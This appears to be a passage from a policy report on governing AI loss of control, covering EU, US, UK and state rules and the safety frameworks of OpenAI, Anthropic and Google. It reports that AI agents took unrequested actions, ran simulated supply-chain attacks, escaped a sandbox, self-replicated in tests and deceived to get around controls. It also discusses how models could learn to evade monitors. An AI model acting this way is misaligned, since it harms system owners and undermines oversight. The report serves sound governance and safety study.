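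OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, which complicates the defence because signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before it goes on sale. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, and a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities that the legislators left out. If the official's reading is rejected, the EU's rules on loss of control would apply only once a model goes on sale, although the incidents that prompted the investigation happened before then.

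## Government testing and agent standards in the United States and the United Kingdom

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a national law on loss of control over AI agents. Both governments run centres that test new models with the developers' consent, and American agencies also write voluntary standards for companies that build or use agents. The binding duties come from American states such as California, which requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents. Some incidents must be reported only if someone has been hurt.

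### NIST's questions about agent security

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began by seeking outside input. Its centre CAISI issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January and gave developers, users and security researchers until 9 March to reply.

The request covers agents whose actions leave lasting changes outside the agent itself. An order placed with a shop counts, while a chatbot's answer does not. CAISI was interested in three sources of danger:

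- Attackers may feed an agent malicious data, either in training or in use.
- Somebody may have built a hidden backdoor into the model.
- A model that nobody has tampered with may still threaten security, for example because it games its instructions or pursues "misaligned objectives".

Goal drift could fall under the last of these, although CAISI doesn't use the term. But the request covers such behaviour only if it threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. If a purchasing agent drifts from buying paper to buying office chairs, it wastes money but leaves all three more or less intact.

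One group of questions concerns execution limits. At the start of 2026, CAISI asked how companies could technically restrict the environment an agent acts in, and how much progress they had made in undoing single actions or whole sequences of them. It also asked how to manage an agent's interactions with machinery, other agents and people who never chose to use it, and whether agents already operate widely on the open internet and how anyone could track their traffic there.

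Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They thought the basic principles of cybersecurity still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help with sharing information, and support for standards, among other things.

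NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which dates from 17 February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent identity and security testing. It is meant to promote adoption and American dominance as well as security. NIST is not a regulator, so it does not penalise companies that ignore the resulting guidelines.

### An identity for each agent

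The most developed part of this work deals with permissions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to adapt existing identity standards to agents, so that computer systems can distinguish an agent from a person and identify whom the agent is acting for.

Today the manager might give the supplies agent her own password for the stationery shop, and the shop could not tell which of them placed an order. Under OAuth, one of the standards that Booth and colleagues consider, the agent would carry its own token, a digital pass that grants particular rights. A second standard, SCIM, automates the creation and cancellation of identities across several systems, so retiring the agent could end its access at all three shops at once. A third, NGAC, allows permissions to change in response to events, so the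 office could use it to withdraw the agent's right to pay once the month's €400 is spent.

Booth and colleagues put the harder problems to readers as open questions. One is how a company can apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. If the manager permits only her three usual shops, the agent is stuck when all three run out of toner, but permitting any shop gives it room to drift. Another question concerns combined data. An agent might put together a delivery schedule and a staff list, each harmless alone, and reveal who is at home on which days.

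The paper also asks how agents could log their intent, as well as their actions, in records that nobody can alter. This is the closest it comes to monitoring for goal drift. Such logs would help investigators, but a statement of intent that looks honest proves little, as the handover experiments of Menon and colleagues showed.

The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October 2026 three of its authors and a colleague from the research organisation MITRE published ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. People become involved when the stakes rise, and the agent cannot alter the record of what it did. The principles also separate what an agent is permitted to do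 from what it decides to try, which is the basic idea of an execution limit. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

The principles cover consumers' agents, whereas the February paper dealt with companies and excluded agents from untrusted outside sources. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles. A practical guide with worked examples is to follow, but in November NCCoE was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and listed the draft project description among the tasks ahead.

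In May 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, the agencies warned that agents able to act on networks are already inside critical infrastructure, and that most organisations give them far more access than they can safely monitor or control.

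### A federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or test agents. The title uses "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI is therefore now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

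National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the agencies' definition of an "SI control incident". One or more agents must take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or ensure human oversight. An event that comes close is a "near-miss". The definition does not require damage, so it is much closer to safety engineers' idea of lost control than to the catastrophe Bengio and colleagues have in mind. An agent that ignored a stop command for an hour would probably qualify even if nothing broke, although the same event triggers no reporting deadline under the EU's Code of Practice.

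"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If hidden text on a product page makes the supplies agent order forty chairs, the agencies regard the order as instructed and the event as an ordinary security matter. If the agent places the same order on its own, it may be a control incident, provided the departure is significant. Few official documents separate goal hijacking from other departures so clearly. But responders have to know the cause before they can classify the event, and in the first hours they usually won't.

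The practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting.

| Stage | What the agencies recommend | What it could mean for a company testing the supplies agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Least privilege, single-use machines and a strict list of permitted network addresses behind a monitored gateway | The test agent reaches three imitation shops and nothing else |
| Detect | A written boundary for each agent, monitors it cannot touch, and "canaries" that raise an alarm when an agent strays | A fake payroll file that no purchasing agent has reason to open |
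| Respond | Automatic shutdown, a pause for similar agents, cancelled credentials and preserved evidence | All copies of the agent stop, and the company keeps the refused orders as well as the completed ones |
| Recover | A rebuild from verified copies, then a check that monitors and shutdown work | The company replays the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | Notice to those affected, any reports the law requires, and voluntary reports on control incidents and near-misses | A real shop that received a test order hears about it from the company |

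The agencies tell operators to build controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". Many Chinese experts are less pessimistic and expect quotas and credit ceilings to hold. The agencies also say that operators should have senior leaders accept the risk before a run starts or resumes, and should bring in outside auditors. When operators investigate, they should check the facts with people and with models from a different family than the one involved.

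Recovery requires more care if the incident happens in training. If a developer penalises a model every time a monitor catches it breaking out, the model may learn either to stay inside or to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore ask for recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

These are the most specific execution limits in the federal documents, but they are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out systems that are not yet public and have "reduced safeguards". Companies that only use such agents "may" also apply the practices.

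An executive of the security company Mitiga objects to that choice of audience in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. He also complains that the definition leaves out hijacked agents, and that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the host computer and the network but omits the tokens and accounts through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but the objection is fair. NIST's identity principles, published eleven days after the practices, cover part of the gap, though they too are only advice.

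ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a workshop in May at which more than 400 participants discussed why ordinary incident response works poorly for AI agents. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that has accounts on several services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened because the same model can respond differently when run again. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident guide, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can react, which supports setting limits in advance.

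The October practices could gain some legal weight without any new law. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. In China, a regulator might assess a company against voluntary guidance during an inspection, whereas in the United States a judge or an insurer would more likely do so, often only after harm has occurred.

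### The June 2026 executive order

Testing before release is based on a separate document, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers.

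The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. If the developer plans to give a few banks and hospitals the model on 1 October, the government could get access as early as 1 September. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release, although Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the period as a month of access before publication.

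An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the president had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier over concerns about a similar policy. The final text states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

The order does not mention loss of control. It covers models based on their cyber abilities, so a model that hid its skills from testers or resisted shutdown would not be covered if it was mediocre at hacking. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this is of little help when an agent breaks in without being told to. CAISI's agreements with developers are somewhat broader. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes them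 as voluntary arrangements to test models before release for national security risks, with a focus on areas that include cybersecurity and biosecurity.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and a national security memorandum from the same week as a turn towards a more custodial attitude. The order creates a regular channel for testing, through which the government may learn things it would otherwise have learned from the news, but it gives no official the power to delay a release.

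Outsiders can't easily judge how well the channel works. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process for reviewing frontier systems. Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them. Secrecy about the terms on which companies take part seems harder to justify.

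### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

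An outside auditor could still be useful for checking whether a company follows its own procedures. How much this helps against loss of control depends on what those procedures require, because a company could pass the audit by following a weak safety policy.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law doesn't define loss of control any further. This category covers only incidents that kill or injure someone, so it would not include an agent that spent a weekend inside another company's servers without hurting anyone.

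An incident can also occur without injury if a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Using deceit during ordinary work to disable a shutdown script like those TC260 describes could qualify. The exception for tests makes sense, since laboratories would otherwise have to report each time they succeeded in provoking deception, but it also means that much of the evidence about deceptive models never reaches the state through these reports.

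California's SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. On this point, California goes further than the EU's AI Act, whose coverage of models still in testing is disputed.

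New York's legislature first chose a wider definition of a safety incident. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This would have covered many cases in which an agent oversteps and nobody is hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and amendments in 2026 moved it close to California's law, though New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

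Illinois has its own law, SB 315, so a developer operating nationwide may have to check a single event against three statutes.

By narrowing its definition, New York gave up early warnings in exchange for fewer and clearer reports. Under the original definition, a company might have had to decide every day whether some odd behaviour was evidence of increased risk. Under the narrower one, the state learns about most agents that escape their limits only if the developer volunteers the information. The federal definition of a control incident currently carries no duty, but it would suit a reporting law better than either because it depends on whether the agent compromised a control, which can often be determined from logs.

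### How the AI Security Institute tests for loss of control

The United Kingdom has focused more on measurement. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models from leading developers with their agreement, but it cannot demand access or stop a release.

Some of the Institute's tests assess whether a model has the abilities it would need to escape human control. Others give an agent a legitimate task and record whether the agent goes beyond it. The first kind measures capability and the second measures propensity, two of the three factors that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for loss of control. The third factor, access, depends on where people deploy the agent, so it cannot be determined by testing the model alone.

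Self-replication is one of these abilities. A model that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, and keep the copies running, would be hard to switch off. The Institute's *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) breaks self-replication into smaller tasks, such as obtaining money and computing power or running a copy on a new machine. Success rates in the Institute's self-replication evaluations rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

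The tests show how quickly an ability can go from almost absent to common, but they do not show that a model would try to escape. The models worked in controlled, simplified environments, and a success rate on separate tasks is not the chance of a complete escape. If an escape required four independent stages, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, a model would get through all four only about 13 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), even if nobody noticed and intervened.

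When those figures came out in December 2025, the government said in its summary that no model in the Institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In a July 2026 test, however, agents had live internet access, so their actions could affect real systems, and they took 19 unauthorised actions over 122 runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, about 8 per cent.

The rate is uncertain because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate for the same agents and tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 14 per cent. The result is an even weaker guide to how other agents would behave in ordinary offices. A simple count also gives trivial and serious oversteps the same weight, and does not distinguish goal drift from misread instructions. However, because the unsanctioned actions were clustered, ending each run at the first one would have prevented up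 to nine of the 19, which is a strong argument for automatic stops.

The September result concerns GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In such an attack, an intruder reaches its target through software or a supplier the target trusts. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the systems it hit were outside the assignment.

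The exercise was a simulation, so it harmed no real supplier. The Institute also tested a pre-release version of the model, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore reflects what the model tends to do with few safeguards in place, and customers who use the released product with its filters on may see a much lower rate. The figure also comes from one kind of scenario, in which an attack was possible, and an agent doing routine work such as ordering office supplies has fewer opportunities to attack.

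The newer model carried out the unrequested attack more than four times as often as the older one. It may be more willing to exceed its task, or it may simply be more skilled, since a weaker model could attempt the same attack and fail. A count of completed attacks cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the difference hardly matters when deciding how tightly to contain the model.

### Evidence before rules

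The argument for testing before writing rules is that nobody knew enough to write good ones. When models failed at self-replication more than 95 per cent of the time, a legislator might reasonably have left it out of the law, and two years later the law would have been out of date. Officials can also learn from tests which limits matter. The July runs suggest stopping an agent early, whereas a rule drafted without them might have relied on better instructions.

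The other argument against fines is that developers would have less reason to cooperate if they expected one for each bad test result. Developers have let the Institute test an unreleased model with its protections off. The EU is trying to get similar access by law, and its AI Office has already had to send formal requests.

Test results do not oblige anyone to act. If the Institute finds that a model attacks systems it was never asked to touch, the developer decides whether that is acceptable, and a competitor can decline the test. The American order also leaves the decision to the developer. Good evidence may embarrass a company into adding safeguards, but that pressure is weak when the results are confidential.

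Voluntary reporting of incidents that affect others has also been slow. According to TechRadar's article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents had breached a government system, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. Several of the year's incidents, including the intrusion at Hugging Face and Kimi K3's escape from the Institute's own sandbox, happened during tests. Testing can therefore cause harm and needs its own limits, even when governments use it as a first step while they consider rules.

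The argument for waiting was strongest when there was little to measure. It still holds for capability thresholds, because legislators can't use a 29.2 per cent rate in a simulation to decide where to set the limit for release. It is much weaker against requiring companies to contain agents during tests, or to tell a system's owner promptly that an agent has been inside it. Neither requires predicting what the next model will be able to do, and the October practices already describe how a company would do both. Making them compulsory would lose some goodwill, but probably not much among companies that say they already do both.

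The British government has promised AI legislation but has not yet produced it. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

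## The safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves

After the British AI Security Institute tests a new model, the developer still decides whether to release it, and the developer's own safety framework should guide that decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish such a framework. They adopted them voluntarily, although the EU now requires developers of the most capable models to have one.

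All three rely on capability thresholds. A developer would apply these to the model inside the supplies agent long before an office manager connects the agent to a shop. The companies differ more on loss of control, which is harder to capture in such thresholds because it also depends on a model's propensities and access.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but version 2, from April 2025, is still the published version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

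OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers loss of control mainly under self-improvement, one of its three tracked areas, because an AI system that greatly accelerated AI research could outpace the people supervising it. The framework lists several abilities more closely related to loss of control only as research categories, including working alone for long periods, underperforming on purpose in tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards. OpenAI studies these abilities but has set no thresholds for them that would oblige it to act. A model could therefore become much better at evading supervision without triggering any requirement, as long as it stayed below the High threshold in the three tracked areas.

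*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomes the new framework's attention to misalignment (a conflict between a model's goals and what people intended) when OpenAI uses its models internally. The previous framework had only one sentence on alignment. But the critic considers the proposed safeguards inadequate, and objects that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework commits the company to little.

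Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to add a risk tier that its Preparedness Framework lacked. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. This framework has tiers for the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice specifies, including loss of control. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

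OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders mostly depend on the results OpenAI chooses to publish when it releases a model.

OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributes the provision to growing competitive pressure.

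### How OpenAI designated Astra as Critical

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in its upcoming model Astra. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of internal test results and expert assessments. OpenAI had not yet classified the model but acted on the uncertainty, which is the cautious choice because it doesn't require proof of danger first. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

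The security measures that followed were largely execution limits. Help Net Security lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, sandboxed execution, and monitoring for risky actions, along with encrypted model weights. OpenAI paused any work involving Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model's cyber abilities before release.

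On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was expanding chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. This is a considerable burden for a company short of time and chips, and a rival that monitors less avoids it.

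OpenAI made the designation on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing the individual steps. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by the model.

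OpenAI did not give most customers the full hacking ability of its model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. The company acknowledged that these limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work to fix their own vulnerabilities.

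The threshold clearly had practical consequences, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard, so OpenAI had to work one out while Astra was already in development. It paused some of the work and continued the rest. This complied with the rule only if the new security requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI had to judge that itself while standing to gain from the release.

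The designation also provides little information about whether Astra would stay under control, because it measures only how well the model can hack. The unrequested attacks that the British AI Security Institute recorded in its simulation are evidence about whether the model would hack without being asked, but the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for that.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

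Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a separate threshold for misalignment. A system crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

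This threshold depends partly on the model's capabilities and partly on how much people rely on it and what access they give it. The supplies agent, with its three shop accounts, would not meet the threshold, but the same model might if Anthropic used it to write the software that trains its next model. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that major AI companies use extensively themselves. Such a system could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence that people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

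Anthropic assesses what a system could do if something directed it towards sabotage, so the company doesn't need to show that the system has a tendency to commit sabotage. This avoids the problem that a model might hide its tendencies during a test. The company considers tendencies later, when it assesses how likely the harm is.

When a system crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to describe the system's capabilities and propensities, its own monitoring practices and the overall level of risk in a published Risk Report. The policy also contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, a developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. The argument could draw on several kinds of evidence:

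- Restrictions, separation between internal systems and code review give the model few opportunities for sabotage.
- Tests show that it cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which would generally have to go unnoticed.
- The company monitors or restricts what the model does internally.
- Other tests indicate that the model does not tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage its users.

Anthropic's duty to report is firmer than its duty to contain, because it expects to keep meeting this standard but does not guarantee it. One reason is that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

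A separate threshold covers AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI-driven research dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

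In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI's contribution doesn't count as dramatic acceleration if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. The definition affects oversight because the policy classes a model that crosses this threshold as "highly capable", and the main provisions on outside review and delaying development refer to that category.

### Who decides at Anthropic, and what outsiders can check

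Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development or deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that competitors' systems pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it.

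The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, it also analyses that model separately. For a riskier model that it uses only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the increased risk. Customers have no access to such a model and may not know that it exists.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't properly judge the conclusions, or if the trust asks for a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. However, they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive well after the chief executive has approved the plan. Anthropic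 wants reviewers to finish before the board does, but doesn't require it.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, the company also has an outside party check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, as its version history shows (Anthropic, 2026).

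### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and completed a further assessment. Anthropic had also committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did.

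Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its safety framework on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies do not. The company also found its detailed lists of safeguards for future capability levels too rigid, so it stopped writing them and now asks for an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

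Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint helps only if others join in. If one company paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused could also no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

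Anthropic still commits itself to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models:

- If it has clear evidence that it is ahead and no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

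Neither commitment covers the case that worries many critics most, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic would then not be clearly ahead, and not all of its competitors would have strong safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the April 2026 revision that it remained free to pause, but it has not promised to do so in this case.

One commenter on the forum LessWrong called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*'s change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", and thought the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional. Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, but it would have been just as plausible in 2023, when the company made the original promise. The change also shows that the promise was weaker than it appeared, since Anthropic could withdraw it.

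Anthropic had earlier dropped a threshold more directly related to loss of control. Its first policy, from 2023, treated autonomous replication and adaptation as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further evaluation, because it no longer believed that the abilities it had originally described required those safeguards.

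### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic published a decision that shows why it found fixed thresholds difficult. The old policy set a threshold called AI R&D-4 for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from misalignment, where a model pursues the wrong goals, and explain how it had reduced them.

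Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, so this duty did not apply. But it admitted that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It therefore published one for Opus 4.6, rating the risk as very low but not negligible.

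The decision combined two judgements. One was about ability: whether a model can automate a junior researcher's job is a yes-or-no question, and the answer determines whether the rule applies. The other was the sabotage report, which also has to cover what the model tends to do, what access it has and whether anyone would notice sabotage. This makes the report more relevant to loss of control than OpenAI's Critical threshold for Astra, but also harder to check, because two careful reviewers could accept every test result and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is "very low".

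The February rewrite extended this approach by requiring regular Risk Reports. Anthropic now has to explain its reasoning even when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is an improvement on the old policy. But crossing a threshold now has fewer automatic consequences.

### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind uses for its models, comes closest to naming loss of control as a trigger. Version 3.1, from 17 April, includes a level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it is so good at discovering and using details of its surroundings, and at getting around basic oversight, that without additional safeguards Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

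This is a Tracked Capability Level, the lower of Google's two kinds of threshold. Such levels cover significant but not severe harm. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses how much misalignment risk remains, including from high-risk uses inside the company. It considers the model's tendencies as well as its abilities and the company's defences. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

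Google can also accept the risk without extra safeguards if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. These judgements apply to external release and high-risk internal use. Google doesn't require them before further development, so it could keep training a model that had reached the level while still deciding whether the model was safe to use.

The stricter Critical Capability Levels include two for AI research. A model reaches one if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. At these levels Google also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and recommends stronger protection of the model's weights. Google sets a somewhat lower alert threshold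 to identify models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. The governance section is only one paragraph long, and an employee who disagreed with a release could not learn from it who had the final say. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement overall, particularly because of the new tracked levels, but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

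Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This provision doesn't cover a model that reaches the stealth level, because that level is tracked, not critical, even though Google defines it by the possibility of losing control. A regulator would have to learn about such a model another way, such as through the reports that the EU requires.

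Like the other two companies, Google takes competitors into account. It may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. This can be true of a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one lowers the standard for all.

### A Chinese framework with yellow and red lines

Capability thresholds also appear in a Chinese framework. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers loss of control alongside misuse, accidents and broader risks to society. Its thresholds are yellow lines, which give early warning, and red lines, which mark risks that the developer should not tolerate.

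The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, it should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both. On paper, the red-zone rule is stricter than Anthropic's current policy because the suspension does not depend on what competitors do.

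The framework also covers where people will deploy a model, what could cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. A model would therefore get one assessment as the supplies agent and a different one if it controlled a hospital's network. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested recent models against the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None crossed a red line, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication and for strategic deception.

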